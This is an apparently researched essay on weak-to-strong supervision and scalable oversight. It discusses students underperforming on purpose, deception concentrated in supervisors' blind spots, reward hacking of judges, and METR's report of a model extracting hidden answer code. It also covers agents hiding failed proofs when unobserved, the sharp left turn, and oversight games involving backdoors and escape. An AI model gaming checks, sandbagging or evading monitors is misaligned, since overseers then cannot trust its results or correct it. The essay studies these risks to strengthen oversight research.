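As part of a larger plan, Burns and colleagues assume that base models lack long-term goals and so won't set out to deceive their trainers. They hope to elicit superhuman abilities from such a model and use them to build an aligned system, which might have goals. They don't claim the assumption holds by default, and they want researchers to test it.

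Many later experiments use students that have had further training after pretraining, including Feng and colleagues' reasoning models. An argument about base models doesn't directly cover these students, although their further training is no evidence that they have hidden aims.

PGR would not reveal an uncooperative student, because the ceiling also depends on the student's cooperation. Suppose a proof judge could reach 98% but underperforms however researchers train it, scoring 75% after training on weak labels and 90% after training on the answer key. If its supervisor scores 60%, PGR is 0.5. The researchers would learn that the ceiling was too low only if another method got more out of the same model.

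### Building a conflict into artificial sandwiching

If the two models in artificial sandwiching differ only in ability, the small model's best strategy is to copy the large one's answer. A small model that scores 60% alone would score 75% by copying a large model that scores 75%, without overseeing anything. To test oversight, researchers have to build in some misalignment between the two models.

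Debate makes one copy of the strong model uncooperative by assigning it the wrong answer to defend. That copy has an incentive to mislead only because of the side it was given, and the judge knows that exactly one debater is defending a wrong answer. A model with aims of its own could mislead on some questions and not others, and two copies that shared an aim might have no reason to expose each other. A good debate result therefore shows only that a judge can cope with a debater assigned to the wrong answer.

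Researchers could instead give a single adviser a fault and not tell the judge what it is. In chess, a weak player could consult a strong program that sometimes recommends a random move, or one that sometimes recommends a move that looks sound but loses. Random faults are easier to build, but they imitate conflict poorly. If an adviser on proofs gives the wrong verdict at random a quarter of the time, a judge who asks five times and takes the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If the adviser is consistently wrong about a fixed quarter of the proofs, the judge will be right 75% of the time however often they ask.

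In sandwiching with human overseers, researchers usually leave the model as it is, and most of its failures probably reflect a lack of skill. For example, a lack of knowledge is enough to explain why GPT-3.5 gave wrong answers about contract law.

Researchers can sort a model's failures by training a copy of it on specialists' verdicts. Suppose the original misjudges 30 of 100 proofs and the trained copy still misjudges 16 of those 30. Those 16 are probably beyond the model's skill, while the other 14 might need only better instructions or a little training. To attribute mistakes to a conflict of aims, the researchers would have to show that the mistakes depend on the reward, for example by comparing a copy rewarded for accuracy with one rewarded for pleasing the proofs' authors.

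### Adding a conflict to weak-to-strong training

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) added a second, conflicting objective to weak-to-strong training in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. A weak model taught a stronger one, the student, to recognise the less harmful of two replies. In one version, an extra term rewarded the student for preferring the harmful reply. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from examples of helpful replies, since helpfulness sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

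Because of the conflict, the student got some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The researchers' deception score is the share of these errors that were on questions the strong model knew and the weak model didn't, where a supervisor would be least able to notice them. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer a probability of at least 0.75 after training on correct labels.

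In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher and rose as the ability gap between supervisor and student grew, with some exceeding 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model. The pattern was similar when the labels gave only the supervisor's preferred reply and not its confidence. Using an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the score somewhat, but giving the student only labels that were both confident and correct did not.

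The score needs a baseline, because some losses would fall in the supervisor's blind spots by chance. Suppose that without the conflict a student judges 750 of 1,000 proofs correctly, 170 of them in the blind spots. If the conflict makes it get 100 of those 750 wrong, spread evenly, about 23 will be in the blind spots, for a score of 0.23. A score of 0.40 would then be evidence that the losses are concentrated in the blind spots, but 0.25 would not. Yang and colleagues made a related comparison and found that the score rose faster than the blind spots' share of all items. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

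There is a simpler explanation, at least for the version with the extra term. That term has weight *α* and applies whenever the student already leans towards the harmful reply. If the supervisor gives the harmless reply a probability of *w*, then minimising the loss on that item alone moves a student on the wrong side towards

*w* / (1 + *α*)

With *α* = 0.5, as in the main experiments, this is below one half only if *w* is below 0.75. The extra term can therefore hold the student to a wrong answer only where the supervisor is less than 75% confident, which is how the study defines what the supervisor doesn't know. The losses would be concentrated there even if the student had no information about the limits of the supervisor's knowledge.

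This calculation treats each item separately, which real training doesn't, and it doesn't cover the version with helpful examples. The researchers also report similar patterns with other thresholds. But low-confidence labels generally counteract a competing objective less, and omitted labels don't counteract it at all, which may be why training only on confident labels didn't help. Researchers could test this by shuffling the supervisor's confidence levels among items while keeping its verdicts. If the losses follow the shuffled confidence, the strength of the labels explains them.

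The study is still useful if we read the score as a measure of where damage occurs, not of intent. It shows that a second objective can do much of its harm where the supervisor is least likely to see it. In the version without a conflict, students also did worse in the supervisor's blind spots than students trained on correct labels. The researchers are cautious about this result because the supervisor's labels are more often wrong in those blind spots, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those errors from deception.

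### Why an accurate reward model can still fail

Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and didn't use them in reinforcement learning, so they left open whether a reward model with a high PGR (performance gap recovered) would withstand reinforcement learning. Their plan assumes either that a small amount of optimisation will be enough, or that researchers can make the elicited concepts robust. Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on easy problems, but the resulting model solved only a few more hard problems.

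Accuracy and robustness come apart because optimisation searches for outputs with unusually high scores. Suppose a proof-writing model produces sound proofs 30% of the time, ordinary flawed ones 69% of the time, and 1% of the time a flawed proof of a kind that the reward model scores above everything else. If the reward model makes no other mistakes, it ranks a sound proof above a flawed one in 98.6% of comparisons. Now let the writer make *n* attempts and keep the one with the highest score. The result is sound if there is at least one sound proof among the attempts and none of the misleading kind, which has probability

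0.99^*n* − 0.69^*n*

This rises from 30% for one attempt to 88% for ten, then falls to 53% for 64 and 8% for 256. The chosen proof's average score never falls, so anyone who watched only the score would keep adding attempts.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect, called over-optimisation, in 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as judged by a stronger one, whether developers use reinforcement learning or pick the best of many attempts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes their main figure, which plots scores from the reward model being optimised against alongside scores from a separate reference model. The gap between the two lines measures the damage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds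 that too much training can make a model wordy, flattering or rigid even when no measured score reveals a problem.

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust outputs they disagree on, but models that learned from the same weak supervisor may well share its mistakes.

### Recent tests with imperfect judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school maths problems with another language model's approval as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results, in per cent, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps. Before training, the model solved 61% of the test problems. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially ranked a correct solution above a wrong one.

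| Source of reward | Judge's ranking accuracy | Solutions accepted, before and after | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70 | not recorded | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 | 78 → 99 | 43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 65 → 93 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 | 69 → 90 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 66 → 78 | 61 |
| The answer key | – | – | 65 |

Every recorded acceptance rate rose, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In a check on 500 problems, training on the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so the method can improve this model. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gained little even from the answer key, so its flat results are harder to attribute to the judges.

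The better judges were fooled less. Wang also asked whether the judge's lead over the model it grades determines how soon the judge is fooled. In the two comparisons planned to test this, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, which counts against that idea. But every judge except Qwen3-0.6B was at least as large as the model it graded, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the student, which is the case that matters here.

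It also shows that a rise in accuracy on sampled answers can be mistaken for an improvement in mathematical ability. With the three-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps. Its accuracy when giving its most probable answer to each problem rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the noise. Training had mostly made the model give its most probable answer more often.

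*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended medical and science questions. A grading model checked each answer against the criteria in a rubric, and three leading models served as a reference panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Among criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

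A better grader could not make up for a poor rubric. Even with the better grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers when it used the rubric, but the original model's when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A rubric that graded proofs only on whether they addressed each case could have the same effect.

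Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric by default. In each run, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak grader's reward kept rising until about the end. Developers could therefore use the difference to decide when to stop training without an answer key. However, it depends on how the model interprets the rubric, so it might miss a misunderstanding shared by the model and its grader.

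The direction of a grader's mistakes matters as well as their number. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training on an exact check for 150 steps raised a model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With a faulty check that measured only recall, and so didn't penalise irrelevant additions, the check's score ended at 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. Another faulty check ended up scoring the model well below its true score, but the true score still rose to 0.84 and 0.88 in two runs. Overlooking errors is therefore more dangerous in a reward model than rejecting sound proofs, although a model would learn nothing from a check that rejects everything. Ordinary accuracy, and any PGR calculated from it, counts both kinds of mistake equally.

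### Rewards that come from a weak model

The graders in these experiments were imperfect, but they hadn't learned from a weaker model's labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models the way Burns and colleagues did, with supervisors of one to two billion parameters and students of eight billion. They then tested each student on preference data from the source it was trained on and from other sources.

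Students' gains on the dataset they were trained on often failed to carry over to other datasets. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on its training dataset but by only 0.52 on another. A second, trained with the confidence loss, had a PGR of more than 15 on its own dataset, because the gap in the denominator was almost zero, and a net gain of −0.39 points on a different one. A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to the pretrained model's gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on unfamiliar data.

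Trying a reward model on a new dataset is a milder test than optimising against it with reinforcement learning, because nobody chose the new examples for their high scores. A reward model that fails on the new dataset is unlikely to work under heavy optimisation, but passing does not guarantee that it will.

Feng and colleagues based their reward on how a small, weak teacher model differed before and after reinforcement learning. Their students improved, but a larger reward did not reliably mean a better student. In one test, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) moved a student further in the teacher's direction than training on 2,000, but the student scored 45.6% on competition problems, compared with 48.8% with the shorter limit. This is probably because, late in a long response, both versions of the teacher are processing text unlike anything they would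 write, so the difference between them becomes large and meaningless.

Their remedy adjusts how strongly training keeps the student close to its starting point. The constraint tightens when the average reward is positive and loosens when it is negative, which keeps the student from just collecting reward. This fits the hope that a little optimisation will be enough. But because the teacher had learned from an automatic check, the result is weaker evidence about rewards that come from fallible human judgement.

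### Running the optimisation check

To find out whether a weakly trained proof judge survives optimisation, researchers need a second model that writes proofs.

1. Train one copy of the judge on weak labels and another on the answer key, and measure both on ordinary proofs.
2. Train a copy of the writer against each judge, with the same settings. If the budget allows, reward a third copy directly with specialists' verdicts.
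3. At regular intervals, have each writer prove new theorems. Record the judge's score, the share of proofs that specialists accept, and how far the writer has moved from its starting point.
4. Choose when to stop without using the specialists' verdicts, then report the result at that point, at the best point and at the end.

Suppose 30% of the writer's proofs are sound at the start. Training against the weakly taught judge raises this to 42% and then lowers it to 25%, while training against the judge taught with the answer key raises it to 50%. Training against the weakly taught judge therefore recovers 12/20 = 0.6 of the available gain at its best and −5/20 = −0.25 at the end. The judge's PGR on ordinary proofs would be the same at both points.

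Picking the best of many attempts is an easier first test than reinforcement learning because it needs no further training. With 256 attempts at each of 100 theorems, specialists need to read only the attempts picked as the best of *n*, for a few values of *n*. If the share of sound picks is already falling at 64 attempts, there is little point in running reinforcement learning.

A judge that fails this test may still be useful. Burns and colleagues describe another use for elicited abilities, in which people consult the model by hand without training anything against it. A judge that fails after thousands of steps of training against it may still provide a helpful second opinion on a proof written without reference to it.

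### When the student exploits the scoring

Current models already exploit the way researchers score them, even in ordinary tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. It was measuring the model's ability to complete long software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

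| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Training that rewards high scores could produce this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the model has long-term aims. But it still makes it hard to assume that a capable student will do a task only in the way its supervisor intends.

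The same choice of scoring can change a stand-in's result. Suppose a student judges 75 of 100 proofs correctly but found six of those verdicts in a file it wasn't meant to open. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 90%, PGR is 0.5 if the six count as successes and 0.3 if they count as failures. Leaving them out gives 69 out of 94 and a PGR of about 0.45, assuming the other two scores don't change. But leaving items out can remove the most informative ones, and METR lost all its data on several long tasks this way. Researchers should publish the result under each treatment, though all three count undetected cheating as success.

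## What none of the three setups tests

Undetected cheating counts as success because researchers can penalize only what they notice. With a superhuman student, undetected ordinary mistakes would count as success too. The three setups avoid this problem by using questions that people have already answered, which also makes pretraining leakage likely. They can show that a supervision method worked on those questions, but not how anyone could tell whether it worked on questions that nobody can answer.

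### When there is no answer key

Without an answer key, researchers can't measure any of the three scores in PGR or train a ceiling model. They could try to extrapolate instead. Burns and colleagues leave open whether researchers can estimate a student's errors without labels, and whether trends in those errors hold over many orders of magnitude. Suppose the proof judge is wrong about 2% of school-level proofs, 4% of undergraduate ones and 8% of graduate ones. If the rate keeps doubling, it will be 16% on research-level proofs and 32% one level beyond that. Specialists can check the 16% by refereeing research-level proofs, but nobody can check the 32%. The trend could easily break there, because a student that had learned to predict people's verdicts would look accurate until people began to make mistakes.

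Researchers can also estimate how many errors everyone has missed. Suppose two specialists check the same proofs separately. One finds 12 flawed proofs, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second specialist found half of the first one's 12, so her 10 are presumably about half of all the flawed proofs, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that every flaw is about equally easy to find. If another 30 proofs contained errors too subtle for any person to find, neither list would include them, and the estimate would still be 20.

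### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the problems had been open, so there was no list of known answers to grade the manuscripts against.

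OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Knowing which is right would be useful, because with a more dangerous product the developer's own checks would have to catch the mistake before release.

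Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures would help anyone testing a proof judge, because the test needs flawed attempts as well as successful ones.

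### What formal proofs can settle

The best reply to the missing answer key is that checking some answers doesn't require a person who could have found them. A program such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a formal proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 don't. The formal proofs may also be unevenly spread. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

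Suppose researchers use the formally proved results as an answer key for the judge in the running example. All of these results are true, so a judge that accepted everything would score 100%, and the test wouldn't measure how often a judge accepts flawed work. The researchers can't treat the other manuscripts as flawed, since a missing formal proof may only mean that nobody has written one yet.

A formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but the judge has to decide whether the written argument contains an error, and whoever formalised the result may have repaired a faulty step. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* makes the related point that mathematicians must still assess a verified result's assumptions and significance.

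A better test is to record the judge's verdicts now and score them as the evidence comes in, since OpenAI says it will keep adding formal proofs and corrections. Suppose the judge assesses 200 unverified manuscripts. A year later, formal proofs or confirmed errors have settled 45 of them, and the judge was right on 40 of those. Its accuracy is 89% on the settled manuscripts but could be anywhere from 20% to 97.5% on all 200, depending on the 155 still open. The 89% is a good estimate for all 200 only if the settled manuscripts resemble the others, and they were probably easier to formalise or refute.

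Outside mathematics, the main obstacle to using formal proofs is stating what needs to be proved. If a model writes a million lines of code, a formal proof can show that the code meets a written specification, but people have to write and understand that specification, and the proof covers only what they included. Nobody knows how to specify formally that a program is safe to run in the world, or that medical advice serves the patient's interests.

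### What later consequences can settle

People can check many answers by what happens next, even when they can't check them in advance. For example, they can see whether a patient recovers or a chess move leads to a win. This has an advantage over expert opinion because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone understanding the reasoning.

Learning from outcomes works best when they are frequent, quick and relatively harmless. A run of good outcomes is weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 300 uses without a failure, researchers can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they would need about three million uses without a failure. If one failure could be catastrophic, they can't collect that evidence by using the system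 and waiting to see whether it fails.

The outcome can also mislead, as when the system in the vault example tampers with the camera. A capable system running a company could likewise make the accounts look healthy when they aren't. People can use consequences to grade the student only if it can't control what they observe, and someone has to establish this separately for each case. Other consequences arrive too late to be useful, or depend on so many other causes that nobody can tell whether the advice was good.

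### From correct answers to conduct

Suppose an answer key existed for every question and the proof judge got 99% of them right. The researchers would know what the judge can detect, but not what it would do with that ability if they put it in charge of adding, editing and deleting entries in a shared library of proofs. If its training for the new job rewarded the number of theorems in the library, it might add proofs it could recognise as flawed, or weaken a definition so that a broken proof passed.

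The three setups mostly test verdicts and other single answers, so they can't rule this out.

The reply is that a model's judgments can be used to train behaviour. Burns and colleagues suggest using weak supervision to elicit a few abilities that would help with this: judging whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether behaviour follows the user's instructions, and whether code contains security holes. Developers could then use the resulting model as a judge and train an agent with its verdicts as the reward. If this worked, people would only need to supervise the judge, which is much closer to what the three setups test. The plan is reasonable, but a judge that scores well on a test set would not be enough.

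The judge would need to withstand heavy optimisation, which the previous section showed is difficult. It would also need to see enough of an agent's work to recognise harm, because an agent may take hundreds of steps that are each harmless alone but harmful together. For instance, it might copy a password in step 40 to debug a program, then use that password in step 300 to open an account. A judge that reads one step at a time would miss the connection, and a judge that reads only the finished work might miss both steps.

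Long tasks also require a much lower false-alarm rate than a typical test does. Suppose one step in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags 95% of harmful steps and 1% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is about 99%, but over a job of 500 steps it would raise about five false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be for harmful steps. Training on these flags would mostly teach the agent to avoid harmless behaviour that the judge tends to flag.

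A further difficulty is that a judge of true and false statements measures truthfulness, not honesty. Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model reporting what it believes, and truthfulness as the report being true. An agent that reports a flawed proof as sound is untruthful, but it is dishonest only if it noticed the error. To reward honesty, developers would have to find out what the agent believed. Burns and colleagues also suggest eliciting several related concepts and checking that the answers are consistent. If a judge calls some code safe to run but also reports a back door in it, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, though consistent verdicts could all be wrong too.

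The last requirement is that the agent keeps behaving well when the judge can't see what it does. Researchers could test this with today's systems by adding a stage to a weak-to-strong experiment. They would train a proof-library agent against a weakly taught judge, then give it jobs in which the judge can't see some of its actions. Suppose the agent hides failed proofs in 12% of jobs before training. After training, it does so in 1% of jobs when the judge sees everything and in 7% when it doesn't. The training would have improved the agent's conduct, but about half of the apparent improvement would depend on the judge seeing everything. The test would cover only misconduct that the researchers know how to detect.

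### The sharp left turn

Even a test of conduct would describe the agent only as it is at the time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, argued in a 2022 essay that the central problem comes later, when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but the good behaviour it learned does not. He called this the sharp left turn.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this produced a general ability to solve problems. People then used that ability for things selection had never tested, such as flying to the moon. But their motives didn't come to match what selection had favoured. Many people use contraception, for example. The table breaks the argument into premises and shows how much evidence the three setups can provide about each.

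| Premise | What the stand-ins can test |
|---|---|
| Training on enough tasks eventually produces skills that work far outside those tasks | A small part. Easy-to-hard experiments test harder problems, usually of the same kind |
| The change is fast compared with the time people need to respond | Nothing. Researchers choose models of fixed ability |
| Skills spread because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason well | A small part, through transfer between tasks |
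| No similar force pulls a system's goals towards those its developers intended | Nothing. The experiments grade verdicts, not goals |
| Good behaviour learned under supervision therefore fails to extend to the new situations | Only whether judgements extend, not whether conduct does |
| By then, the system can prevent people from correcting it | Nothing. Researchers can always retrain or delete the student |

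The disagreement is mostly about the premise concerning goals. Soares argues that effective problem-solving has a fairly simple structure that almost any task will reward, but that this structure works equally well for any goal. His argument allows for a system that understands perfectly well what people want, so weak-to-strong results don't count against it, even though students often applied the intended concept correctly where their supervisors failed. A set of correct verdicts can't settle whether the system will act on that understanding, which is what his argument concerns.

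The evolutionary analogy is weaker than it first appears. Developers can, to some extent, inspect a model, test it in unusual situations and stop to fix a problem, none of which was possible in natural selection. Language models also learn from huge amounts of text about what people value, which has no counterpart in evolution. These differences are reasons to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but they don't show that supervision will hold, and we can't judge how likely either outcome is from a single historical example.

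There is some evidence that later training can undo good behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues took models with standard safety training and fine-tuned them to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many areas unrelated to programming. However, training on bad examples caused this change, while Soares's argument is about systems that simply become more capable.

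### Letting the student grow

Researchers could test a mild version of growth after supervision by changing the order of training. The experiment would go as follows.

1. Train a proof judge on weak labels and measure it against the answer key.
2. Train it further on something that raises its mathematical ability but involves no verdicts on written proofs, such as solving problems with an automatic check of the final answer.
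3. Measure the judge again, and find the new ceiling by training an equally improved copy on the answer key.
4. Take another copy of the original model, give it the same mathematical training first, and only then train it on the weak labels.

The earlier scores of 60%, 75% and 90% give a PGR of 0.5. Suppose the extra training raises the ceiling to 96% but leaves the judge at 75%. PGR falls to 15/36, or about 0.42, because the judge's ability has improved while its verdicts are only as accurate as before. If the copy that learned mathematics first reaches 82%, supervision worked better after the extra training, and developers would do well to repeat it whenever a model improves.

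If the judge instead rises to 82% without further supervision, that would be mildly encouraging. But the experiment would still involve a gradual gain, a task that people can grade, and a model that only gives verdicts. It can't simulate a sudden jump to abilities that nobody has seen.

### Small steps

The usual reply to the sharp left turn argument is that developers could proceed in steps small enough for supervision to keep up. Burns and colleagues similarly assume that somewhat superhuman models will exist for long enough to help people solve the rest of the problem, and that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. They suggest that supervision might then have to bridge a gap of at most a factor of 10,000 in effective compute.

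Their own experiments covered gaps of up to seven orders of magnitude, so the number is within the range they tested. But all their models were below human level on much of what matters, and the same factor might mean something quite different above that level. Whether the two assumptions hold depends on how fast AI develops and whether developers are willing to wait, and no training experiment can determine either.

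Burns and colleagues tested a chain of models in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on. In chess, they used two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. This raised PGR compared with direct supervision, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with model size instead of levelling off as it had under direct supervision.

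A hypothetical example shows why a chain can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles and three larger models have ceilings of 52%, 66% and 82%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly with a PGR of 0.1, that model reaches about 44%. If each model instead supervises the next larger one, with a PGR of 0.5 at every step, the three models reach 46%, 56% and 69%. The largest model then gains 29 of the 42 available points, an overall PGR of about 0.69.

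The chain gave only small improvements in preliminary experiments on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because on those tasks PGR had held steady or risen as the gap between models widened. If direct supervision in the example had a PGR of 0.7, it would reach the same 69% without any intermediate models. A chain therefore helps most where large steps do badly and small ones do well, but in reward modelling even the small steps did badly.

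### Nested oversight and the size of the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper estimates how often such a chain would succeed when the stronger model works against its overseer.

They had language models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and gave each model separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. An overseer rated *G* beats an adversary rated *H* with probability

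1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The table shows the predicted success of the whole chain when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. At that gap, people comparing the two models' answers would be expected to prefer the stronger model's about 91% of the time.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap | Which side gains more from general ability |
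|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through group discussion | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% | Adversary |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseer |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. The debate figure is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would score by guessing, even though it is much higher than the others. None of the four results is reassuring for a plan that relies on such a chain.

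These figures already assume the best number of steps for each game. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose that skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability, and that the overseer has a lead of *L* points when the two models are equally able. With a total gap of 400 points and *n* equal steps, the formula of Engels and colleagues gives an overall success rate of

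[1 / (1 + 10^((400/*n* − *L*)/400))]^*n*

If *L* is 600, the success rate is 76% with one step, 83% with two and 80% with four. If *L* is zero, it is 9% with one step and 6% with two. Splitting the gap helps only when the task already favours the overseer, so choosing such a task may matter more than adding steps.

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and calculated the results for chains from those. They also created the adversaries by prompting, and note that playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a back door that worked but no better at hiding a working one, so part of the adversary's advantage was ordinary programming skill.

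A larger problem is that the calculation treats a model as trustworthy once its overseer has won, but catching a Mafia player in a lie doesn't make that player a reliable overseer. A real chain would need some way to use detection to produce a model that people can trust, and the games don't include one. The percentages are best read as a warning about how quickly chains can fail, and they don't measure a particular developer's chance of success.

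### How reliability compounds

A chain works only if every step does. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

For a chain of five steps to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The experiments report a student's average score and rarely measure the probability that a whole round of supervision produces a model fit to supervise the next. To estimate that probability, researchers would have to repeat the complete procedure many times and count the failures. Even if all of 20 runs succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as about 86%, which would give 47% over five steps.

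Checking between steps can improve the odds. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, and people detect half of all failures and repeat the failed step once, the success rate rises to 94.5% per step and 75% over five steps. But detecting a failure requires some kind of answer key, which becomes harder to obtain with every step above human level. The later steps are therefore likely to be the least reliable, so a calculation that treats all steps as equally reliable may overestimate the odds.

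### Failures that several methods share

Developers could also apply several methods to the same model, so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where any one is enough to prevent a disaster. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, the risk of disaster is still 10%.

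Shared causes have the opposite effect in a chain. If the five steps above all failed under the same conditions, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 59%, because the steps would all work or all fail together. Anyone assessing a plan therefore needs to know whether all its parts must work or just one.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions under which they might fail. They judged weak-to-strong training vulnerable to six:

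- AI abilities advance suddenly or to an extreme level.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Several AI systems cooperate against their overseers.
- Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, as in the insecure-code experiments.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

The exception was cost, because weak-to-strong training fits easily into how developers already work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was vulnerable to five of the same six, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback was vulnerable to all six. Adding weak-to-strong training to either may therefore provide much less protection than the number of methods suggests. Debate was the only low- or moderate-cost method they judged resistant to early deception, though they thought it would be vulnerable if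 the debaters cooperated. All but one of the seven methods depended on alignment training generalizing safely, which the sharp left turn also calls into question.

Dung and Mai describe these judgements as exploratory. In one of the methods they assess, a person breaks tasks into parts for weaker AI systems. Their table lists this method as safe from deception and from cooperation between systems, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also don't say how likely any of the conditions is, so their analysis can't be turned into a probability of failure.

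Even partial overlap can remove most of the benefit of a second method. Suppose two methods each fail in 10% of cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of cases. If a shared cause makes both fail in 8% of cases and their other failures are independent, both fail in just over 8%. Researchers can measure this overlap on tasks with an answer key by recording which errors each method misses. For example, debate and a weakly taught judge might each miss ten of 100 errors planted in proofs. Using both would leave ten errors undetected if they miss the same ones, and about one if their misses are unrelated.
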